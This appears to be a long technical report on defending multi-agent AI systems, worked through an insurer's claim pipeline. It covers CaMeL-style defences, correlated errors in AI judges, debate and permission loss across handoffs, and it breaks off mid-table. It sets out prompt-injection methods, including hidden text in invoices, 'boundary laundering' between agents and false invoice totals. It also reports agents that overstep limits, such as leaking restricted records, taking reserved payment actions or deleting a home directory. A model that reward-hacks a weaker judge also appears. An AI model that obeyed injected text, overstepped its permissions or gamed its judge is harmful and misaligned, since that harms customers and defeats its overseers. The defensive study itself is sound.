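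Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, office work and messaging, with attacks hidden in the material that tools return. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces earlier results that show one successful attack in 963 trials with OpenAI's o4-mini and none with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With o4-mini, CaMeL completed 62.5% to 81.4% of the tasks in each area. With Gemini, it completed about half the tasks in three areas but only 1.4% in travel.

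Other teams also found CaMeL very secure but often unable to finish its work. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 49 of them when run with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. The teams adapted the software in different ways, so the figures are not directly comparable.

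A system also looks safer when it fails to finish tasks. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 attacked runs in which CaMeL resisted the attack but did not complete the user's task. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls before stopping. Stopping that early gives an attacker few chances, so inactivity explains part of the low attack rate in those runs.

### Why the checks block legitimate work

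Rules about where data may flow account for much of the drop in completed tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, measured the same tradeoff in their own system, which writes a complete plan and checks every flow of data before running it. The flow checks reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53% to 29%, and the share of attacks that succeeded from 0.4% (four of 949) to zero. The attacks in this benchmark, however, are probably milder than those a determined criminal would try.

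Girrens and Wang illustrate the difficulty with an invoice. An attacker can put their own account number on it, so a strict system blocks payment to any account that appears only in the document. But businesses routinely pay invoices, and the amount and the account usually come from the invoice. Asking a model to restate the invoice does not help, because their system does not treat a summary as safer than the text it summarises. An insurer can avoid part of the problem by taking the account number from the customer's record, but somebody outside the company has to supply the repair cost.

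A planner that never sees results also cannot react to them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that most failures on ordinary tasks in its tests arose because the planner had committed to a program before seeing the data. Sometimes an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, which the requesting agent used without noticing the substitution. At the insurer, an agent asked for the policy wording that applied in March might return April's.

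CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The strongest models also resisted most of the attacks without CaMeL. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, none of the 949 attacks on an unprotected GPT-5.5 system succeeded, and 1.5% of those on Fable 5 did. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't make the models immune, since attackers in a large public competition succeeded against every leading model tested. For these models, the main reason to use a barrier is to protect against attacks that no benchmark yet includes.

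### Repairs and alternatives in 2026

CaMeL's tracking has gaps. Garby and colleagues describe a program that could reveal whether a customer has a large bank balance. The program sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false only if the balance is small. When the balance is large, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never tags the variable as secret, even though its value reveals the large balance. They built an alternative whose flow tracking comes with machine-checked proofs. On the banking tests, it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without its policy checks.

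Nikolaou and colleagues' software checks the plan against rules, including rules about the order of steps, before anything runs. An insurer could, for example, require an audit before every payment. In a test on a simulated security team, the software caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers designed most of the seven to break rules that CaMeL cannot easily express, so the result shows that their software adds an ability, not that it is better overall.

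Dongol analyses a simpler barrier called a fence, which permanently withdraws an agent's tools when it first reads untrusted text. Dongol proves that, under certain conditions, such an agent reveals nothing beyond what it would have revealed in doing its job with a model that ignored injections. One condition is that each injection triggers only one tool call. The fence must also act immediately, because an agent that loses its tools a few steps after reading an email may already have obeyed it. The proof does not cover harmful actions that leak nothing, such as a wrongful payment. A fence that removed the payment tool would stop the agent from making one, but the insurer would then need another agent to pay valid claims.

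### Text that becomes trusted at a handoff

Protecting each agent separately does not protect a system in which they pass text to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each running CaMeL. One queried a database, one sent notifications, and an orchestrator directed both. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, but the researchers had planted in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

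The planners of the database agent and the orchestrator never saw the planted text. The orchestrator's program then inserted the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from its user. The planner therefore added a step, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because the text becomes trusted just by passing from one agent to the next.

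Their solution gives every request two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter blocks anything derived from a tool's output from entering it. The other carries data, which the receiving planner can use by name but cannot read. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with the two channels. Every attack that got past the individually protected agents was a case of boundary laundering. Adding the second channel lowered the completion rate for maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

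### What a barrier can hide

A reviewer without sources cannot catch a factual error. If the assessor writes a letter denying a claim because the policy excludes flood damage, when the policy actually covers such damage, a reviewer with only the letter may find it clear and well argued. The Perseverance Composition Engine deals with this by having the Corroborator check the facts first. The insurer likewise needs a reviewer with the documents, and should use one without them only as an additional check.

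Letting only one agent see the original is more dangerous. If the intake agent misreads the invoice and the barrier keeps later agents from seeing it, they may agree with one another more than they would have without the barrier, because they all rely on the same summary.

Letting the auditor read the original reduces this risk. Hidden text could deceive the auditor, but the damage is limited because the auditor has no power. The insurer would lose one check, and the attacker would still need the assessor's approval.

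### When one agent serves several principals

Barriers also have to keep private information from leaking. Suppose two of the insurer's customers collide, and the same agent helps both with their claims. It reads one driver's medical report and later writes to the other driver. With both files in its context, it might mention the injury by mistake, or the second driver might send a letter with a hidden request for the medical information.

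Dongol gives a similar example. Alice allows her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, and the assistant also holds a private reset code from another task. Someone can email the assistant and ask it to include the code in its reply. Alice did not authorise it to send the code, and the leak is possible only because the assistant has access to both the calendar and the code.

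The simplest remedy is to start a new context for every claim and keep nothing from the last one. Peters-Gill and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent called by several others start a new session for each caller, and they warn that any retained history may contain untrusted text. But without a record of earlier claims, the insurer's agent would no longer notice when one repairer appears in thirty suspicious claims.

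Girrens and Wang offer a compromise in which the system stores the results of earlier requests but shows the planner only a description of each one. When a later plan uses a stored result, the result's original restrictions apply again. The planner retrieved the right result in about 90% of the cases where one was available, and 0.2% of attacks succeeded. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their tests did little to examine attacks planted in one request to take effect in another.

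CaMeL's tags can protect confidentiality in the same way. If the medical report's tag allows only the first driver and the assessor to read it, any letter that draws on the report inherits the restriction, and the policy can block the letter from being sent to the second driver. Someone must write the correct list of readers for every kind of document. Willison considers this a serious burden, and also worries that users who are constantly asked for approval will start saying yes to everything.

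### The invoice with and without a barrier

The table shows how two versions of the insurer's system handle the 40,000-dollar claim with the word "approve" hidden in its invoice. Both versions have four agents and the same payment guard.

| Stage | Without a barrier | With a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | The intake agent copies all the text of the invoice into its report, including the hidden word. | A model with no tools fills in a form. Software accepts only a known repairer, a date, listed parts and a number. |
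| Assessment | The assessor reads the word alongside its instructions and may treat it as one of them. | The assessor receives the checked fields as data and never receives the word. |
| Audit | The auditor reads the invoice and the report, so it meets the word twice. | A second model with no tools fills in the same form from the original, and software compares the two. |
| Payment | The guard finds an approval and a completed audit, and asks a person to sign. | The guard accepts an approval only from the assessor, then asks a person to sign. |

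Without the barrier, the outcome may depend on the person who signs, who receives a file in which all the records agree. If the claim were for 9,000 dollars, no person would review it. With the barrier, the assessor judges the claim on its merits.

An attacker who learned about the form would hide a number instead of the word "approve". Suppose the visible total is 4,000 dollars and the white text gives a corrected total of 40,000. The false figure is a valid number in the right field, so the software accepts it. If both models work from the extracted text, they may both record the false figure, and the comparison will show no discrepancy.

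The insurer could have the second model read a picture of the page, where the white text does not show. The two forms would then disagree, and the software could stop the claim. This would catch a crude trick but might miss a skilled one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer screen, tested a comparable defence in which one model examined screenshots and another also used the page's underlying code. An attack that altered the pixels got past both models.

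A customer can also print a false total in ordinary black ink, and every model will record it accurately. The insurer has to check with the repairer to catch this.

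## Measuring whether the checks are independent

Two models that read the same invoice can arrive at the same false total. Before the insurer relies on a second check, or on a vote among several agents, it therefore needs to know how often the agents are wrong about the same claims.

### The jury theorem

The usual argument for a panel is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of judges choose between two answers, each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is then more accurate than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the panel grows. Three judges who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2), and nine produce one 98% of the time. If each judge is right less than half the time, a larger panel is more likely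 to be wrong.

The theorem requires judges' errors to be independent. Once the correct answer is fixed, whether one judge is wrong must not change the probability that another is wrong. Good judges can still agree often, because they are both right. If nine identical judges are each right 80% of the time and always err together, they break this condition, and their majority is also right only 80% of the time.

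### From correlation to a number of votes

To measure dependence, the insurer can take cases with known answers and record a 1 each time a judge is wrong and a 0 each time it is right. The correlation between two judges' errors, r, compares how often both are wrong with how often they would both be wrong by chance:

r = (P(both wrong) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two judges' error rates. The value of r is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same cases.

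Now suppose that k judges have the same error rate, so each judge's score has the same variance v, and that every pair has the same correlation r. The variance of the panel's total number of errors is the sum of the k variances and the k(k − 1) covariances, each of which equals rv:

kv + k(k − 1)rv = kv × (1 + (k − 1)r)

With independent judges, the last factor would be 1. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) credits this result to Boland (1989) and Ladha (1992). Dividing by k² gives the variance of the panel's average error, v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. For n independent judges, that variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes, which is how many fully independent judges would carry as much information as the panel:

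n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For nine judges with a correlation of 0.391, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Five such judges already provide 1.95 votes. As k grows, n approaches 1/r, about 2.6, so even a thousand such judges would be worth fewer than three independent ones.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli (2026) measured the correlation of 0.391 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which tested nine models from seven families (groups of models from the same developer) on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. Kohli then simulated how accurate the models' vote would have been if each model had kept its own pattern of errors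 but made them independently of the others, allowing for differences in item difficulty.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Predicted accuracy if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Actual accuracy of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

The panel fell about 8 to 22 percentage points short of the prediction. It beat the best single judge on only one dataset, by a margin that could be chance. More complex ways of combining the votes barely helped, and the best stable method closed only 11% of the gap. However, identifying the best judge requires labelled cases, so an insurer without them might still prefer a panel to a single model chosen blindly.

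Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02%. An insurer that sent only split votes to a human reviewer would miss these errors. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike and reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes.

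Panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same datasets. Kohli estimated this by drawing labels from the pooled answers, without tracking each person's answers. The comparison also favours people because it treats the majority label as the truth, so a misconception shared by most annotators would not count as an error.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

Shared errors are common well beyond these nine models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture were more likely to make the same errors. So were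 more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests the problem will not go away as models improve.

Shared errors affect any agent that grades another's work. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overrated models weaker than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

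Model monoculture, in which many organisations rely on the same model or on models that behave alike, can also cause harm across a whole industry. In a simulation by Kim, Garg and colleagues, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, the share would have been close to zero. Customers could face the same problem if every insurer's assessor misread the same kind of claim.

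Copies of one model are even less independent. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small Llama model bet against one another on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between their errors was 0.70, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, while one copy alone was right 70.2%. Increasing the number of copies from five to 40 made no clear difference.

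Begin and colleagues trace much of this correlation to preference training, in which developers train a model towards answers that people prefer. Between versions of the same model from before and after this training, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. But the questions were about common misconceptions, which may have made the copies' errors more alike than they would be on other topics.

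*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) covers a task closer to reading an insurance policy. Fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, compared with 90.5% for the best model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a majority vote misses it when most of the other models agree on a wrong one. The vote was still more accurate than eleven of the fifteen models, so it offered some protection against choosing a poor one.

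The problem is older than language models. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same software. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Some inputs are hard for everyone, and people with similar training make similar mistakes on them.

### What correlation between pairs leaves out

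Accurate correlations between every pair of checkers are not enough to determine how often all of them fail at once. Suppose three checkers each miss 10 of the same 100 false claims, and each pair has two misses in common. If every pair shares the same two misses, two false claims get past all three checkers, but if each pair shares two that the third checker catches, none do. The error rates and pairwise correlations are the same in both cases.

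*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and measures how often all models fail on the same question. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 questions, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. On 130 multiple-choice science questions from the GPQA set, at least one of 52 models answered each question correctly, so the true rate of shared failure was probably below 3%.

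The difference seems to depend partly on the format. When Chen removed the answer options from the GPQA questions, all the models failed on the same 10 of the 79 questions that could be fully graded (12.7%). With options, at least one of many models is likely to guess correctly. Assessing a claim is closer to the version without options, because nobody gives the assessor a list of possible amounts. But these rates are based on few shared failures, and the plausible range for the 5.2% figure is 3% to 8%.

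The insurer's decision rule determines which rate matters. If any checker can stop a payment, a false claim gets through only when all of them miss it, and Chen measured how often this happens. Under a majority vote, a false claim gets through when most of them miss it, which can happen much more often.

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) studied how many approvals a panel should require. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. A simple majority rule gives wrongly accepting something the same weight as wrongly rejecting it. Choosing the threshold according to how harmful each mistake is, and allowing for the measured correlations between the models' errors, reduced expected loss by 15.7%. About four-fifths of that reduction came from weighing the harm of each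 mistake and the rest from allowing for the correlations. For the insurer, paying a false claim for 40,000 dollars usually costs more than briefly delaying a genuine one, so large payments should need more than a bare majority.

A better threshold cannot remove shared errors. In a simplified version of Li and Hai's model, if each judge is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, the majority would be wrong about 14% of the time even with an unlimited number of judges. Li and Hai found roughly that correlation between model families. Their correlation is between the judges' underlying tendencies to approve and is usually higher than r, so it does not belong in the formula for effective votes.

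### A shared blind spot at the insurer

Suppose the assessor misses 2% of hostile claims, or 200 out of every 10,000, and the auditor misses 10%. If their errors are independent, the auditor will miss 20 of those 200, so 0.2% of all hostile claims will get past both agents.

Now suppose the auditor has the same blind spot as the assessor. It still misses 10% of hostile claims overall, but it misses 60% of the ones that fooled the assessor, so 120 get through, or 1.2%. The auditor still stops some, but six times as many get past both agents as the insurer expected. Testing each agent separately would not show this, because neither agent's own error rate has changed.

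Surprisingly, the correlation in this example is only about 0.24, which is lower than the average Kohli found on any of the three datasets. When errors are rare, a modest correlation can account for most of the failures. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, make the reason clear by rearranging the definition of r:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

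The first term is the share of claims that would fool both agents if their errors were independent, here 0.2%. The second is the extra share that comes from correlation, here 1%. The insurer can lower the total by making either agent more accurate or by making their errors less alike, but a more independent auditor may not help if it is also less accurate.

Ghanem proposes that the insurer divide the auditor's miss rate on the assessor's errors by its miss rate on errors from another source. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and here it is 60% divided by 10%, or 6. To calculate it, the insurer needs a set of claims it knows to be false, including enough that fooled the assessor.

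Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test for shared errors when nobody knows the right answer. A tester asks two models about a statement and, separately, about its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the statements that both models accepted were false, and a tester could prove from the contradictions alone that at least 2% to 11% were false. The insurer could ask both agents whether the policy covers a loss and, in a new session, whether the policy excludes that loss. The test would miss any case where both agents misread the policy in the same consistent way.

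### False consensus

Agents that start with independent opinions can lose that independence if they see one another's answers and conform. The result is false consensus, which looks like several judgements but contains little more information than the first one.

In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, people sometimes gave an obviously wrong answer to match a unanimous group. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that language models do much the same. The models' internal activity showed that agents that gave in still represented the premise behind their original answer. The number of agents that state a view therefore overstates how many have been persuaded of it. Seeing its own earlier answer can also affect whether an agent gives in. In one small model, hiding that answer raised the rate of giving in from 8% to 89%.

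Telling agents to value accuracy does not reliably stop them from abandoning correct answers after seeing others' solutions. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), researchers told agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer. These agents abandoned correct answers about as often as agents that were not promised a payoff, and in many cases more often. Discussion helps only if agents that are wrong can correct themselves, and *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents that began in a wrong majority had particular difficulty doing so.

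Requiring agents to agree increases conformity. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, giving some copies a true background belief and others a false one. During discussion, copies in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, and those in the majority 8%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, copies in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, and the panel's accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

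Panels that mixed different models did better than panels made up of copies of one model. In panels of seven copies, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer more often than a wrong one (16.5% against 8.6%). In mixed panels of seven, they abandoned a wrong answer more often (27.8% against 11.1%), and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

An agent that changes its answer after seeing other agents' answers may not be conforming. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied five GPT-4o agents on questions where they disagreed. Agents changed their answers in 37% of cases when they reconsidered the question alone. Sharing their full reasoning made individual agents more accurate, but the majority vote was no more accurate than when each agent reconsidered alone, and the process used 57% more text. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) reports a similar finding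 by Choi and colleagues, that agents that had debated were no more accurate than agents that had answered independently when both groups used the same voting rule.

The simplest remedy is to have each agent record its answer before seeing anyone else's. Carro and colleagues tested panels of three copies and found that separate votes led to 54% accuracy, ten points higher than forced consensus. With human judges, voting was the most accurate method, and discussion after the judges had formed their own views had no measurable benefit.

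A blind vote stops agents from copying one another's errors, but it does not remove errors they already share. Kohli's nine judges voted without seeing one another's answers and were still worth only about two independent votes. Blind voting also cannot help if a false fact has reached every agent through a shared file, or if the agents coordinate deliberately. At the insurer, the auditor should record its own view of the claim before it reads the assessor's decision, and the system should keep that first view in the file.

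### Using different models

Replacing copies of one model with different models reduces correlation. In Begin and colleagues' experiments, it lowered the correlation from 0.68 to 0.40, which raised the value of a ten-agent panel from about 1.4 independent votes to 2.2. Li and Hai found that repeated runs of the same model were almost perfectly correlated, so taking the majority of three runs improved results very little.

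Choosing models from different companies adds less independence than people might expect. In Kohli's MNLI test, pairs from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44 and pairs from different families 0.39. The most similar pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model. A panel with the best judge from each of the seven families was worth only 1.93 independent votes. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a slightly different way of reading the models' judgements, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from not using the same model twice, rather than from switching companies.

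The models should also be about equally good. Chen tested all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models and found that voting was, on average, 2 to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best model in the group. This was because the weaker models could outvote it. When Chen combined models of similar quality, the groups beat repeated runs of the best model by an average of 2.7 points.

Choosing models by how differently they behave, rather than by who made them, also reduces errors slightly. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), panels selected for measured diversity gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels on all ten benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, they gave 9.0 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 9.9 for the other panels.

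An insurer limited to one model could give its copies different roles. Begin and colleagues assigned ten copies roles such as sceptic and domain expert, which reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without clearly changing accuracy. Using a second model of similar quality for the auditor is still a better starting point, but the insurer should not assume that this makes the audit independent.

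### Checks that are not models

Ordinary software does not share a language model's blind spots when it checks something it can calculate or look up. At the insurer, it can add up the items on an invoice, confirm that the policy was in force on the date of the loss, or search earlier claims for the same invoice. A persuasive letter does not affect these checks.

Ghanem argues that such tools, along with mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification, can restore independence for the kinds of error they cover. By contrast, two models from different vendors may have learned from much of the same public text. Ghanem proposes a plan for testing this argument but has not measured how much the tools help. Like the payment guard, the tools give the wrong result if the rule or the data they use is wrong.

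People can provide a different kind of independence, particularly when a decision depends on what a rule was meant to achieve. But Ghanem points out that a person who reads the machine's verdict first is no longer fully independent of it. The person who signs the insurer's large payments should therefore look at the original documents before opening the agents' summary.

Models can be more accurate than people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate in judging claims about COVID-19 after hearing a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. A human check is most useful where the person has information the agents lack, for example from a phone call to the repairer.

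### Advisers with opposed aims

Another approach, called debate, is meant to help a checker that may be weaker than the agent it checks. In this method, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI advisers argue for opposite answers and the checker judges between them. Each adviser has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, unlike the agents in the group discussions described above, which try to reach an answer together.

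Experiments with human judges have given mostly encouraging results. In the COVID-19 study, debate improved people's accuracy by 6.9 points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3. Carro and colleagues asked people about unfamiliar scientific developments and arranged for about half to start with a false general belief. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consulting a single adviser made no significant difference. Even after the debate, people answered more than 40% of the two-option questions incorrectly.

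In both studies, the single adviser argued for the correct answer only half the time, which made it easier to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) compared several ways of assisting human judges against a stronger alternative, in which people consulted a capable model that was free to give its own answer. None of the methods did better overall than this alternative. An insurer should therefore compare debate with the best assistant it could use, rather than with one assigned to defend a false claim half the time.

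When the judges are AIs, the effect of debate depends on the models. Carro and colleagues found that debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% when the researchers had not given it a prior belief. Most of the other models showed no clear gain, and one small model's accuracy fell from 72% to 48%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a fairer comparison in which the main adviser always defended its own answer. The study tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. Adding a critic improved the weaker judge's performance in three pairs by 7 to 16 points on a score that weighs right and wrong answers equally, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs.

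The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising mistakes and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. With only five pairs, this explanation is plausible but not established. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model on mathematics problems. When a weaker AI judge alone decided the rewards, the model gradually learned to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate for much longer and raised the model's best score from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training with the correct answers, which developers often do not have, reached 77.3%.

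The critic could also learn to fool the judge. In early runs without a length limit, its critiques became much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this, though Kenton and colleagues warn that a short limit can stop the critic from explaining a complicated mistake.

The insurer could use the same idea for disputed claims. After the assessor proposes a payment, a critic using a different model, at least as capable as the assessor's, would write one short case against it, and the auditor would check each point against the policy and the original documents. The insurer should test this both on claims the assessor got right and on claims it got wrong, because a critic that always objects may persuade the auditor to reject valid claims.

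## Keeping permissions intact when work is handed over

Even when the insurer's agents judge a claim correctly, one of them may get round the limits on its role by asking another agent to act for it. A limit can also disappear by accident. If an agent summarises a medical report without copying the confidentiality restriction, the next agent has no reason to keep the summary private.

### The confused deputy

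In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem between AI agents, where an agent without a permission sends a request to one that has it, and the second agent treats the request as approved.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem as one where the agent is allowed to use a resource but the user who started the task is not. Suppose a user who cannot open the personnel database asks for every employee's salary. If the agent has administrative access and runs the query, it has identified the user correctly but acted with its own permissions instead of the user's.

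An outsider can exploit the same weakness through boundary laundering, in which planted text becomes trusted when one agent passes it to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user allows an orchestrator only to read invoices. The orchestrator forwards a stranger's request for a payment to a finance agent without mentioning that limit, and the payment service accepts the finance agent's instruction because the agent has a valid login.

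### Why language models are prone to it

Reid and colleagues point out that developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind an instruction. As a result, an agent tends to treat a request from another agent as if its principal had approved it. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), models that are now more than a year old ran malicious commands for another agent even when they had refused the same commands from a person.

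Newer models also rarely check whose request they are serving. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested ten models in a simulated company. An assistant that could read only the public staff directory took an employee's ordinary planning question to a specialist agent in human resources, finance or security. The specialist could read the full record, including fields closed to the employee. In 70 of 90 runs, restricted information reached the employee, who had not asked for it. No specialist used the tool it had been given to check who was asking and which fields that person could see.

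The researchers made leaks likely by telling the specialist to trust its colleagues and answer fully, so 78% is not an estimate of how often real companies leak data. When the software sent the employee's verified permissions with the request, none of 20 further runs leaked anything, and the assistant still answered the question in all 20. These runs used only one model, and the test of usefulness only checked for a relevant keyword in the answer.

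The wording of a handoff can also make a request look approved. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, told some agents that a planner had already "validated and approved" a harmful task. This made some models more likely to comply and others less likely. Telling the agents to evaluate the task independently sharply reduced compliance. Most of the models were small or old, so the exact rates matter little now, but the insurer can still avoid the risk by having its payment agent check the claim's record for the approval instead of relying on another agent's statement that it exists.

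### Limits lost in ordinary work

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) argues that permissions would remain a problem even if nobody could inject a prompt. Agents delegate tasks, retrieve data and combine results, and the original limits must still apply at each step.

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often those limits fail when no attacker is involved. In each of its 600 office tasks, agents had to do some preparation but needed the user's approval for certain actions. In one, they had to check a queue of vendor payments and draft a batch without paying anyone. They still had the payment tool, so only the user's instruction kept them from using it.

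On average across five models, a single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, a network of equal agents in 0.7%, and a hierarchy, where supervisors pass work down to other agents, in 11.7%. The rate for hierarchies rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. Hierarchies also completed more tasks (97.1%, against about 86% for the other designs), so an insurer that looked only at completion rates would choose the riskier design.

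More than 70% of the lost limits were dropped at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the task. A cautious model further down can hide this loss. With GPT-5.6 Sol in every role, hierarchies often dropped the user's limit but took a reserved action in only 1.0% of tasks. When Sol led and the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano did the work, the rate was 24.9%, compared with about 9% for all-Nano hierarchies.

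Xu and colleagues also describe an incident from July 2026. A user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project folder, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent that had access to the whole file system, though the user's request had not authorised that access.

### The POLIS experiment

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports results from POLIS, a research programme on rules for AI agents, which compared several ways of keeping a restriction in force. In the scenario, a planner works for an organisation, Alpha, and holds a restricted file. Alpha has a specialist who can do the job, but a specialist at another organisation, Beta, offers a better result. The planner may send the file to Beta only if Alpha approves the transfer or the file's terms allow a sanitised version to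 leave.

The planner could take up to six actions, such as changing the file, asking for approval or delegating the job. If a guard blocked one action, the planner could try another. Abdullah X created pressure by lowering the reward for finishing the job inside Alpha from 10 points to 8, 5 and then 2, while the reward for using Beta stayed at 10. Asking for approval before using Beta earned 9 points, so once the Alpha reward fell to 8 or below, breaking the rule by using Beta without approval gained the planner only one point over the best permitted route.

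The scenarios came in four kinds:

- The planner could finish the job inside Alpha without any conflict.
- The outside route directly broke the rule.
- An ordinary change to the file, such as relabelling it, could make the transfer look permitted.
- The file's terms allowed the planner to sanitise it and then send it out.

With six subject areas and four levels of pressure, this made 96 scenarios. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2) ran each scenario under six conditions, for 384 runs per condition.

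Abdullah X counted an attempted violation when the planner chose a prohibited action, and a realised violation when the action took effect. Ordinary software decided the outcome, so no model had to judge whether a violation had occurred.

| Condition | How it worked | Realised violations | Jobs finished without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No institution | The planner knew of no restriction | 46 (12.0%) | 332 (86.5%) |
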